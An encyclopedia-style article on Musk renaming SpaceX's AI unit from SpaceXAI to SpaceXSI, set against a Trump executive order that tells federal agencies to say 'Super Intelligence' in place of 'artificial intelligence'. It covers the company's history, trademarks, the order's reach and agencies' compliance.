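# Elon Musk's renaming of SpaceXAI as SpaceXSI after Trump's "Super Intelligence" order

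## What Musk announced and what the words mean

SpaceXSI, short for SpaceX Super Intelligence, is the artificial intelligence unit of SpaceX, the American rocket and satellite company that Elon Musk runs. Its best-known product is the chatbot Grok. Musk founded the business in 2023 as xAI, and it was renamed SpaceXAI in July 2026. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". On October 4, Musk wrote on the social network X that the unit's name would change again. News outlets immediately connected the two events, including Fox Business that same afternoon in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026).

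The company now uses the new name in its contracts and on its X account. Much of the older vocabulary remains, some of it in documents the company wrote.

### The unit and its products

Grok is the name of both a family of AI models and the chatbot that runs on them. The main ones are large language models, programs that learn the patterns of language from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write prose or produce computer code. According to Real Python's *Grok*, a reference page for programmers, the leading model for text and code is grok-4.7, and three older versions remain available. Separate models handle speech (grok-voice) and pictures and video (grok-imagine).

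Several products carry the name too. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), in *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), counted five at the start of December: the Grok assistant; Grok Build, for writing software; Grok Bot, for office work; an interface that lets outside developers use the models; and Grok Origin, a store of code meant for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). Grok Build has absorbed Cursor, a programming tool. SpaceX finished buying Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, on August 14, in a deal that valued Cursor at $60 billion.

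SpaceXSI's job advert *Member of Technical Staff* places the Colossus supercomputers at the bottom of the business, the Grok models above them, and the applications, including X, on top. The unit's boundaries are not quite clear, however. In brand guidelines that carry an older date, SpaceXSI (2025) calls itself a separate company from X, and X's terms of service govern the use of Grok inside X.

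*SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) attributes the growth of SpaceX's AI revenue to leases of computing capacity, the Cursor purchase, Grok, and reported deals with Anthropic and Google, two rival AI developers. AI revenue was $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (EconoTimes, *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex*, 2026), up from $813 million a year earlier. Cursor contributed $608 million, or about 8 percent, according to 凤凰网. The AI business brought in more than Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, so Musk was renaming one of the company's main sources of revenue.

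### The posts of October 4

Musk announced the name in an exchange on X on a Sunday, without a press release. He first posted, "No more AI. SI. It's better." A user called X Freeze then asked about changing SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI, and Musk replied, "Yes, we will make that change." He also wrote that "SpaceX is a super intelligence company" and joked about "SI slopcore", a play on "AI slop", the common name for low-quality material that people produce in bulk with AI tools.

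The only reason Musk gave in these posts was "It's better", and he did not say better at what. He also did not mention Trump or the order in them. Only the timing and the initials connect the rename to the order. They are strong circumstantial evidence, but they do not establish his motive.

Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026), published the same day, reported that Musk had given no timetable or further information. SpaceXAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment, and its X account still had the old name. A day later, the company's website had not changed either, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will become SpaceXSI* (2026). TechSpot also noted that Musk has announced things that never happened, such as a cage fight with Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. Doubt about the renaming was reasonable on October 5, because Musk's announcement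 was only a one-sentence reply to a stranger.

### Where the new name has taken hold

The company's X account reportedly switched to the new name within about a week, and by December 1 it had the handle @spacexsi and the display name "SpaceX Super Intelligence".

The contracts are better evidence of the name change than the X account, because anyone with the password can rename a profile and change it back. A contract tells customers whom to sue or ask for a refund, so a company's lawyers have good reason to get the name right. Under SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated on October 27, a person who signs up for Grok makes an agreement with SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, a Nevada company with its main office in Austin, Texas. Going by the terms, the name was in use no later than 23 days after Musk's reply.

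The company's other documents do not help establish the day of the change, because someone added the new name to older texts. SpaceXSI's *Third-party bot terms* (2026) use the new name, although they took effect on August 22, six weeks before Musk's posts. The name is also on a California privacy report that covers requests from 2025, when the company was still xAI. The brand guidelines use it too, under the date February 14, 2025, almost twenty months before Musk announced it.

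These replacements changed the company's name but kept the term "artificial intelligence", despite Musk's "No more AI". In the terms of service, SpaceXSI still describes itself as "a company working on building artificial intelligence to accelerate human scientific discovery". The terms also provide for a notice on Grok's output that "artificial intelligence" generated or altered it. In its brand guidelines, SpaceXSI asks outsiders to use the same description of the company when they mention it in press materials.

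SpaceXSI goes further in its job advert, telling applicants that "SpaceXSI is building Super Intelligence to help humanity understand the universe" and referring to "the full Super Intelligence stack". But it still uses the term "AI" when it tells candidates that they need no prior AI experience and asks for a "passion for AI". The most likely explanation is that someone rewrote the company's standard introduction and left the job description unchanged.

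The oldest of the three names is still in use online. The company's website is still x.ai, and customers still write to support@x.ai. The terms of service refer to a "SpaceXSI Community License Agreement", but the link to it leads to a page under the account name xai-org on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The job board with the advert lists the employer as "X.ai". These leftovers are weak evidence that the company is reluctant to adopt the new name, because changing a web address breaks links and logins, and companies often keep an old one for years.

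Musk calls SpaceX "a super intelligence company", but the parent company's legal name has not changed. The cover of SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report to the Securities and Exchange Commission for the quarter that ended on September 30, gives the name as Space Exploration Technologies Corp., with shares that trade under the symbol SPCX. EconoTimes reported that the filing identifies "Super Intelligence" as a new name, apparently for the segment that holds SpaceX's AI business. A segment is a part of a company whose results investors see separately, so analysts will see the term every quarter even if they don't use it.

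Judging by the press, most people have not adopted the term "Super Intelligence" so far. EconoTimes wrote "AI Segment" in its headline and "Super Intelligence" in the line below. Gerut's October 20 headline used "AI revenue". In December, 凤凰网 used the name SpaceXSI and explained it to Chinese readers as SpaceX's artificial intelligence business. *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) credits the product to SpaceX, which avoids the question. Real Python's page on Grok gives all three names in one sentence, with the current one first and the other two after "formerly". Writers use SpaceXSI to name the company but still write AI for what it makes.

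### Artificial intelligence, superintelligence and Super Intelligence

The computer scientist John McCarthy and three colleagues introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They meant machines that behave in ways people would call intelligent in a human being. The term doesn't require any particular level of ability, so it covers both a spam filter and Grok.

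The word "superintelligence" does specify a level of ability. The idea goes back at least to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked as a codebreaker with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

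The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the concept its usual modern form. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he defined a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". To meet the definition, a system must outperform humans by a wide margin and do so in nearly every domain. A chess program that beats every grandmaster meets the first condition but not the second, because it can only play chess. In a 1998 paper, Bostrom had explicitly used the best human brains as the standard. His definition is also broader than Good's, which was about machines, because an "intellect" could be a computer, an enhanced biological brain or a network of many minds.

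The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence", two capitalised words, as its name for all artificial intelligence, including spam filters. The usual term "superintelligence", one word in lower case, means a level of ability far above the best human minds in virtually every field.

"Super intelligence" and "superintelligence" sound the same and are easy to confuse in print. TechSpot ran into this problem the day after Musk's posts, when it wrote about Zuckerberg, who had reportedly started saying "super intelligence" for AI in general but was already known for talking about superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. To explain Bostrom's sense, TechSpot had to describe it as "an AI (or SI)" that greatly exceeds human performance.

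In "No more AI. SI." Musk treats the two abbreviations as names for the same thing, as the administration does. His statement that "SpaceX is a super intelligence company" is ambiguous. He may have been using the label to say only that SpaceX makes AI, which nobody disputes, or he may have meant the concept, which would be a large claim about what SpaceX has built or intends to build. His spelling, two words without capitals, does not settle which he meant. In the job advert, the "full Super Intelligence stack" consists of computers, models and applications. People in the industry ordinarily call this an AI stack, and replacing "Super Intelligence" with "AI" would not change the sentence's meaning.

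## The company's three names in 2026

Musk's AI business began 2026 as xAI, became SpaceXAI in July and became SpaceXSI in October. Musk announced the first change on May 6, and the company made it on July 6. He announced the second on October 4, 90 days after the first took effect. Some lists include more names because the company's legal names changed on different dates from its brand. Quartz, for example, lists X.AI Corp. as an earlier name than xAI, but that was the legal name of a company the public already knew as xAI.

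### How xAI came to belong to SpaceX

Musk founded xAI on March 9, 2023, with 11 AI researchers, several of them from Google DeepMind, and announced it that July. Condon and O'Brien (2026), in *‘Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale’*, trace his decision to start the company partly to his dislike of OpenAI, which he had helped found. According to Quartz, xAI started as a public-benefit corporation in Nevada and had dropped that status by May 2024. The directors of such a company must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' profits. xAI's product was Grok.

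In March 2025 xAI bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which Musk also owned. Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, puts the price at $33 billion, all in shares. The purchase gave xAI the posts that X's users write. A holding company, X.AI Holdings Corp., came to own both businesses, which kept their brands.

SpaceX bought the holding company on February 2, 2026, again for shares. SpaceX did not disclose the terms, but Quartz reports that the deal valued xAI at $250 billion and the combined company at $1.25 trillion. Tesla, Musk's car company, had revealed a $2 billion investment in xAI the month before. Gerut points out that the deal left Tesla's shareholders with preferred stock in a SpaceX subsidiary.

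The purchase gave xAI a new owner and changed it from a corporation to a limited liability company, a simpler form that large companies often use for their subsidiaries. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission, defines "xAI" as X.AI Holdings LLC or, before the merger, X.AI Holdings Corp. Musk had controlled SpaceX, xAI and X all along, so SpaceX recast its past accounts to include the results of the other two.

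Customers would have noticed little of these changes. The company still called itself xAI, and under SpaceXSI's terms of April 10, anyone who signed up for Grok still contracted with X.AI LLC, a Nevada company.

### Why SpaceX bought xAI

Musk's main stated reason was to put data centres in orbit. AI models need large amounts of electricity and cooling, and Musk wrote on SpaceX's website that sources on Earth could not meet the demand, even in the near term. Satellites in almost constant sunlight could power the computers, and SpaceX has the rockets to launch them. Mogensen writes in *Elon Musk fuses SpaceX with xAI* that the network could have up to one million satellites. Musk estimated that within two to three years, space would be the cheapest place to generate computing power for AI.

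That estimate looks optimistic. Mogensen notes that Starship, the rocket SpaceX is developing for such launches, was behind schedule and had not yet shown it could reliably put satellites into orbit. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the Associated Press in January that he would be surprised if data centres moved from land to orbit. Google did start a research project on the idea, called Suncatcher. But in its June 1 filing, SpaceX expected to begin deploying its computing satellites in 2028 at the earliest, about when Musk had predicted they would already be the cheapest option.

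SpaceX was preparing to go public, and the merger also let it offer investors rockets, satellite internet, AI and a social network in a single company. Critics thought xAI needed the money. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes a business with billions of dollars in debt, well-funded rivals and little revenue compared with SpaceX. *xAI Blasts Off*, a friendlier account, likewise describes the merger as opening the way to "richer financing" for AI research.

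Financing explains the purchase better than the orbital plan does. SpaceX regularly launches satellites for paying customers and could have launched xAI's computers on the same terms without owning xAI. But xAI had heavy debts and large plans, so it had much to gain from joining a company that was about to raise tens of billions of dollars.

### The May announcement and the June listing

Tesla North's *Elon Musk Merges xAI Into SpaceX to Create New ‘SpaceXAI’ Brand* reports that on May 6 Musk announced that xAI would dissolve as a separate company and that its products would carry the SpaceXAI brand. The announcement coincided with a deal to lease the Colossus 1 supercomputer to Anthropic. Musk used the new name two months before the company adopted it, saying he was comfortable with the lease because "SpaceXAI had already moved training to Colossus 2".

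SpaceX's lawyers must also have prepared for the new name before Musk announced it on May 6. USPTO (2026), the American trademark office, lists an application for the name SPACEXAI that SpaceX filed that day. It covers eight classes of goods and services, including chatbots, satellite internet, social networking and rocket launches. It is an "intent to use" application, for a name that the applicant plans to use but has not yet put on the market. The October announcement, a reply to another user's suggestion on X, showed no sign of similar preparation.

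Musk's May 6 statement announced a plan, and the dissolution itself went more slowly. SpaceXSI's terms for business customers, updated on May 12, still call the company xAI and name X.AI LLC as the other party. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) summarises the risks SpaceX saw for its "xAI subsidiary" later that month. X.AI Holdings LLC was still in the June 1 filing, so xAI still existed as a legal entity less than two weeks before SpaceX went public.

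SpaceX had filed confidentially for an initial public offering on April 1, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), and the filing became public on May 20. The shares began trading on the Nasdaq on June 12. The offering was the largest on record, raising $75 billion at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion, according to *xAI Becomes SpaceXAI as Musk Completes the Rebrand*.

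Outside investors could now own part of the AI business, but they had little control over it. SpaceX's two main classes of shares are Class A, with one vote per share, and Class B, with ten. SpaceX warned buyers before the sale that Musk would be able to decide any matter that needed shareholder approval. He therefore had little reason to fear that shareholders would block a subsidiary's new name.

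The AI unit kept its name and products after the listing, but the listing documents showed how much the business had grown beyond Grok. Anthropic was paying $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, and Google $920 million. SpaceX had also invested $12.7 billion in AI in 2025, more than three times what it put into rockets and satellites.

Some investors were uneasy about this part of the company. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports that the SOC Investment Group asked about impairment testing, which checks whether an asset is still worth the value stated in the accounts. Fortune (2026) reported that by early August the shares had lost about half their value since peaking at $211 in the days after the listing. Capital spending, a major question for investors, was $18.4 billion in the second quarter, including $15.8 billion on AI.

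### The change to SpaceXAI

The company dropped the xAI brand on Monday, July 6, but Grok kept its name. The company renamed its X account @SpaceXAI and posted a short video in which the old logo turns into a new one in SpaceX's style. SpaceX had owned the company for five months by then.

Gizmodo (2026) called the animation embarrassing but the name "a massive win for clarity", because writers would no longer have to explain that SpaceX owned xAI. This is a fair point, since "SpaceXAI" identifies both the business's owner and what it makes.

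The new name also caused a misunderstanding. *SpaceX rebrands as SpaceXAI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that SpaceX itself had taken the new name after merging with xAI. Yet it also quoted Nikita Bier, X's head of product, describing SpaceXAI as "a division of SpaceX". *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026) attributed the change to xAI, whose account had announced it.

Moon was right. SpaceX bought xAI and renamed it but kept its own name, as its financial reports show. SpaceX published its first results as a listed company on August 4, four weeks after the rebrand. Both SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026) and Patra and Kapadia (2026), in *SpaceX postQ*, identify the company as Space Exploration Technologies Corp. The same name is on the cover of its report for the following quarter.

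### What the second change altered

The first name change followed SpaceX's purchase of xAI and Musk's announcement that xAI would stop being a separate company. The new name identified the owner. The second change, which Chu described on October 4 as "another identity change just months after" Musk had brought xAI into SpaceX, did not follow a similar purchase or reorganisation. The unit's owner and its place within the company did not change.

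The second change did appear in the legal documents. Grok contracts were with X.AI LLC in the spring and with SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC by October 27. SpaceXSI also guarantees in its terms for business customers that this LLC is "duly organized, validly existing, and in good standing" under the law of the place where it was formed.

X.AI LLC and SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC are both Nevada companies with the same role, so they are most likely one company that changed its name. It is also possible that SpaceX set up a new company and moved the contracts to it, or that the old one had a third legal name between July and October. The difference is small for customers. In both April and October, the consumer terms covered Grok, the online encyclopedia Grokipedia and the company's other services for individuals. The product range did grow in the meantime, but that was because SpaceX had bought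 Cursor.

The second change therefore altered the legal name of a subsidiary and left its owner and its services alone.

### Who owns which name

The older names still appear in official records. According to the Canadian Intellectual Property Office's *XAI GROK* (2024), X.AI Corp. applied for that trademark in Canada in June 2024, and X.AI LLC now owns it. The table lists the main legal entities and trademarks, with the document that connects each one to its name.

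| Name | What it is | Role or owner | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Exploration Technologies Corp. | Texas corporation | Listed parent company | SpaceX, June 1, 2026 |
| X.AI Holdings LLC | Holding company | Parent of the xAI businesses after the February merger | SpaceX, June 1, 2026 |
| X.AI LLC | Nevada company | Party to Grok contracts in the spring | SpaceXSI, April 10, 2026 |
| SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC | Nevada company | Party to Grok contracts in the autumn | SpaceXSI, October 27, 2026 |
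| SPACEXAI | US trademark application | Space Exploration Technologies Corp. | USPTO, August 1, 2026 |
| XAI GROK | Canadian trademark application | X.AI LLC | Canadian Intellectual Property Office, filed June 21, 2024 |
| "SpaceXSI" and "Grok" | Trademarks that the company claims | SpaceXSI | SpaceXSI, brand guidelines |

The parent company applied for the SPACEXAI trademark, while the AI unit claims "SpaceXSI" and "Grok" as its own. In the United States, a business can gain some rights in a name by using it, so the unit's claim does not depend on registration. These rights are usually narrower and harder to prove than those from a registered trademark.

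Bloomberg Law's *Blockchain Gaming Company Says Musk’s X.AI Infringes Trademark* (2025) reports that Ex Populus, a gaming and blockchain company, sued X.AI Corp. over its name in August 2025. Ex Populus argued that it had used "XAI" and applied to register it at least a month before Musk announced his company's name. It also accused X.AI of trying to "bully" it into giving up its rights. The lawsuit gave the company a reason to prefer a longer name that starts with SpaceX, although there is no direct evidence that it influenced Musk.

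Gerben Law's *USPTO Hits Elon Musk's "GROK" Trademark With Another Wave of Refusals* (2025) lists six refused applications for the name "Grok," alone or combined with "XAI" or a logo. The trademark office refused three in May 2024 and three in June 2025. The company has still kept the name Grok through both of its own name changes.

The October change created a new problem for the SPACEXAI application, which still had no examiner on August 1. An applicant that files based on an intent to use a name must show that it is using the name in business before the office registers it. SpaceX could easily have shown this in the summer, but its AI unit has since replaced the name.

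## What Trump's order requires and whom it binds

Executive Order 14434 gave federal agencies a new term for AI, "Super Intelligence", but it requires nothing of SpaceX or any other private company, so Musk was free to keep the name SpaceXAI. The order also doesn't change the law on AI, because it defines Super Intelligence by reference to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence.

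### From the UN speech to the signing

Trump introduced the term "Super Intelligence" on September 22, 2026, in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly in New York. Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) has a long extract. About half an hour in, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and then renamed it. The word "artificial", he complained, "makes it sound fake, and it is not fake". He said all United States documents would use "super" instead from then on, and he hoped the rest of the world's would too. He did not sound certain of success, telling the delegates, "Let's see if I have any power. Maybe I do and maybe I don't."

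Trump introduced the new name while arguing against regulation. Less than an hour earlier, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for more oversight of AI (Borenstein, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, 2026). Leaders of more than 20 countries had already urged binding safety measures (AFP, *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI*, 2026). Trump likened people who warn about AI to those who warn about climate change. He promised to encourage super intelligence, "not rein it in", and to rely on the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies if something went wrong. A more impressive name suited that message, but the leaders who spoke after him kept to "artificial intelligence" (Borenstein, 2026).

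Trump himself had only recently dropped the term "AI". On September 19, Slashdot ran a headline about his proposal for an "AI Force". On October 4, he announced what appears to be the same body under the name "Super Intelligence Force".

Trump also held a vote on the name on Truth Social, his social network. Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reports that "super intelligence" won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes, against "superior intelligence". Those were the only two options, so nobody could vote to keep the old name. Stanciuc places the vote after the speech. But Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) mentioned Trump's "social media polls" early on the morning after the speech, New York time, so he must have held the vote before he spoke or within hours afterward. According to Stanciuc, the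 order cites no other consultation.

Officials began using the term "Super Intelligence" before Trump issued the order. On September 23 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, spoke to the UN Security Council about what advances in SI could do for growth and science. He argued against new international bodies that might constrain those advances. The US officials who briefed reporters on a summit with China two days later also said "Super Intelligence" throughout.

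### Whether Xi Jinping agreed to the name

On September 24, the day of his talks with Chinese president Xi Jinping in Washington, Trump wrote that Super Intelligence would be "a big topic of discussion", according to The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026). The next day he wrote that Xi, "like almost everyone else", had "seemed to like" the new name. The headline of webindia123's *Trump says Xi agreed to his "Super Intelligence" rebranding of AI* (2026) overstates that post. Trump gave only his impression of Xi's reaction, and his word is the only evidence for it.

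In the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting, Xi used the ordinary term, saying "AI must be kept under human control." On September 26, a ministry spokesperson said of the new name that China "attaches importance to the U.S. position and respects the U.S. formulation", according to the translation in ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The spokesperson continued to call the technology artificial intelligence in the same statement.

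Trump therefore probably did raise the term, and Beijing chose not to object. This courtesy required no concession from China and did not amount to adopting the name. Trump's account grew stronger over time. In a CBS *60 Minutes* interview that aired on November 8, he described Xi as "all in to SI, as I call it", which could just as well mean that Xi is enthusiastic about the technology as that he has accepted the name.

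### The text of the order

Trump signed the order on September 29, after a White House summit with technology executives. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, published it on October 2, at page 63129 of volume 91.

The order opens with a justification, which imposes no duty on anyone. It claims that today's leading systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence", as quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). Critics dispute whether "Super Intelligence" is an accurate name for these systems.

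The order mainly requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "AI". According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), this applies to official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory materials. Agencies must comply to the "maximum extent permitted by law", a standard phrase meaning that any statute requiring something else takes precedence. Trump set no deadline for the change.

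Under a more unusual clause, the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old terms "in any applicable setting", according to the text in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a page that tracks the order's effects. Taken literally, this would require officials to ignore a citizen's letter asking about AI. They could hardly follow that reading in practice, because Congress has given agencies duties under laws that say "artificial intelligence", and an agency cannot carry out such a law without acknowledging its words. The phrases "applicable setting" and "permitted by law" leave room for a milder reading, in which agencies avoid the old term in their own writing but still answer people who use it.

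The order does not change existing texts. Statutes keep their wording because only Congress can change it. The government's existing regulations, presidential actions, contracts, grants and technical documents also stay as they are unless someone amends them later. An agency can therefore publish a new report on Super Intelligence that cites an old regulation on artificial intelligence, and both documents will use the correct term.

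The order defines Super Intelligence using the term it replaces, as the "technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code. That section comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* traces to a law of January 1, 2021. The statutory definition covers any machine-based system that can pursue objectives set by humans and "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments".

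Like the everyday term, this definition sets no minimum level of ability, so it covers a navigation app that recommends routes as well as Grok. Both counted as artificial intelligence under federal law on September 28, and two days later the term for them in federal correspondence was Super Intelligence. The change did not add to or reduce any agency's powers over them. In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey calls the immediate change "linguistic, not a wholesale rewrite" of American AI law.

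### The deadline of November 28

The borrowed definition may be temporary, because Trump gave Kratsios 60 days, until November 28, to submit draft legislation with a federal definition of Super Intelligence. Kratsios also had to consider changes to the laws that mention AI and recommend any further action by the executive branch.

It is unclear whether Kratsios met the deadline. No report that he had delivered the draft seems to have appeared by early December, and on December 6 Giella was still explaining the term with the borrowed definition. But the draft goes to the President first, so Kratsios could have delivered it on time without any announcement.

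Wiley expected the draft to build on Kratsios's speech to the Security Council. The firm thought the draft might affect the 2020 act, the CHIPS and Science Act, and the laws that authorise AI research and standards work at several agencies.

The order left the drafters to decide later whether to keep the present definition or reserve the term for the most capable systems. Keeping the definition would mean that federal law applies the word "super" to navigation apps. Under a narrower definition, agencies would need another name for all other systems, because Trump has told them not to use the old one. Either version would need congressional approval to become law.

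### Who has to obey

An executive order is a president's instruction to the officials who work under him. This one applies to executive departments and agencies, not to Congress, the courts, the states, newspapers or companies. SpaceX could have kept "AI" in a subsidiary's name without violating it.

Some executives used the term anyway. The day after the signing, Michael Dell, head of Dell Technologies, put the heading "Trusted Infrastructure for Super Intelligence" on a product post. Two days later, Musk wrote on X that "Super Intelligence (fka AI)" was doing well on accounting tests ("fka" means "formerly known as"). He announced the name SpaceXSI two days after that. Inside the Suits, which recorded both posts, points out that neither man was obliged to use the term.

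Companies that deal with the government will still come across the new term. Wiley expected it to appear in new guidance, calls for bids and other purchasing documents. State laws, international standards and most private contracts still refer to AI. Dickey, a lawyer who advises on privacy and AI, sees the practical task as managing two vocabularies, because the two terms may cover the same systems in one document and not in another. A supplier can do this by adding a line to a glossary, without changing its own name.

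### The Accord and Trump's public pressure

On the day Trump signed the order, the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Trump posted two pages on Truth Social, the second with his signature and those of Musk, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Stanciuc treats the leaders' signatures as part of the order, but *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) describes the Accord as a separate document. Compton is almost certainly right, since a president signs an executive order alone.

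The order is compulsory for the agencies it covers and is mostly about terminology, while the Accord is voluntary and its public commitments are about safety. According to Reuters, the White House said on December 3 that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance presented this approach at the unveiling as a preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

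The public learned the details slowly. Trump mentioned the Accord again on October 4, when he announced the Super Intelligence Force, whose leaders include the Director of National Intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. By the evening of October 5, Inside the Suits had not found the Accord's text on the White House site. None of the reported commitments requires a company to use the term "Super Intelligence". Even so, Musk had signed a document with that term in its title five days before he announced his company's new name.

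Trump's posts went well beyond the order. In one, he called anyone who still says "artificial intelligence" "the enemy". Giella quotes the post without a date, but Truth Social numbers posts in sequence, and this one's number falls between those of Trump's posts of October 4 and October 27, much closer to the first. He therefore probably wrote it a few days after Musk's announcement, too late to have influenced the name.

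The post had no legal force, but people had some reason to take it seriously. In 2025 the White House barred Associated Press reporters from some presidential events because the AP would not replace "Gulf of Mexico" with "Gulf of America", another name that Trump introduced by executive order.

On October 27 Trump asked when *The Wall Street Journal* would change to SI, and added that "in short order, we will be officially BANNING the term" AI "in all relevant documents, and everything else". EconoTimes' *Trump Pledges to Ban ‘AI’ Term, While Existing Order Covers Federal Agencies* (2026) notes that the pledge didn't make clear whether the ban would extend beyond the federal government. The First Amendment would be an obstacle to imposing it on newspapers, because it protects their choice of words from the government. Trump had already told federal agencies to stop using the term in his September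 order. No wider ban appears to have followed by early December.

Trump's later remarks, on December 4, were milder. He called "super intelligence" a "much more accurate term", but added that "sometimes it might be too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". In those last two comments he was using the term in something like its older sense, as a level of ability that could cause trouble.

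### How far agencies have complied

The White House adopted the term in new documents before changing its website. Its September 29 fact sheet also applied the term to earlier policies, mentioning a "National Super Intelligence Policy Framework" from March 2026, six months before Trump proposed the name, and the previous administration's "SI policies". It left the title of "America's AI Action Plan" unchanged.

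Inside the Suits tracked the wording on government websites. On October 2 the White House home page still had "Lead the World in AI" in its menu, and the government's AI.gov site used "AI" 45 times and never used "Super Intelligence". Two days later, a White House statement on science used the new term or its initials seven times and did not use "AI". By October 29 the menu read "Lead the World in SI". AI.gov had become "SI.gov | America's Super Intelligence Initiatives" and no longer used "AI", though one "AI.Gov" link remained in the White House menu. An archived copy of AI.gov from October 8 still had the old title, so the title changed between then and October 29.

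Trump set no date for the switch, so an agency web page that still uses the old term is weak evidence of resistance and mostly reflects how quickly the agency edits its site. By October 2, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary standards for AI, had posted a statement that it was "working to update its communications". The statement matters more than most like it because companies and foreign regulators use NIST's documents and would have to match the new term to their own.

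By December the departments were using both "Super Intelligence" and "AI", sometimes on the same page. Giella found that the State Department introduces Pax Silica, its programme to secure the AI supply chain, as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", then uses "AI" four times further down. The Energy Department announced awards to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", but six of the 12 projects on its list have "AI" in their names. One is AI-extended Interfacial Separations, whose acronym, AXIS, takes its first letter from "AI". Staff seem to have updated only the introductions, as someone at SpaceXSI did with the company's job advert.

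Giella concludes that officials have mostly complied. The evidence supports this for new announcements, where using the term takes little effort and political appointees are likely to notice if it is missing. The evidence is weaker for technical material and project names, where a change can break a reference or confuse a reader.

### California and Congress

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed his own order on September 30, the day after Trump signed his, telling state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence" whatever "rebranded or different terminology" Washington adopted. Giella writes that this "directly contradicts" Trump's order. The orders conflict politically but not legally, because Trump's covers federal agencies and Newsom's covers California's. Many of the large AI developers have their headquarters in California, so they will have to read both orders.

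Congress matters more to the future of the term because it would have to pass any new definition. In a post on December 1, Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, guaranteed that Congress would not use "SI" for artificial intelligence from next year on, except for a leading language model that is close to "the high bar of super intelligence" or has reached it. A single member cannot guarantee what Congress will do, and a new Congress takes office in January. But the disagreement is about meaning as well as loyalty, because Lieu wants to keep the term for a level of ability, as Bostrom used it.

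The same week, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont declared AI a "national emergency" and asked Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. His proposal depends on the distinction between AI and superintelligence, which the order removes from federal writing. If "superintelligence" had the order's meaning, his ban would cover navigation apps.

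## The view that the new name fits, and the objections

Musk said only that "SI" was better. Trump and his officials have made a fuller case for the term, and several technology companies chose "superintelligence" for their own names well before the order. The achievements of the best AI systems in 2026 also make "super" seem less exaggerated than it would have two years earlier. The main objection is that "superintelligence" already had a meaning, and people still need a word for it.

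### The White House's argument

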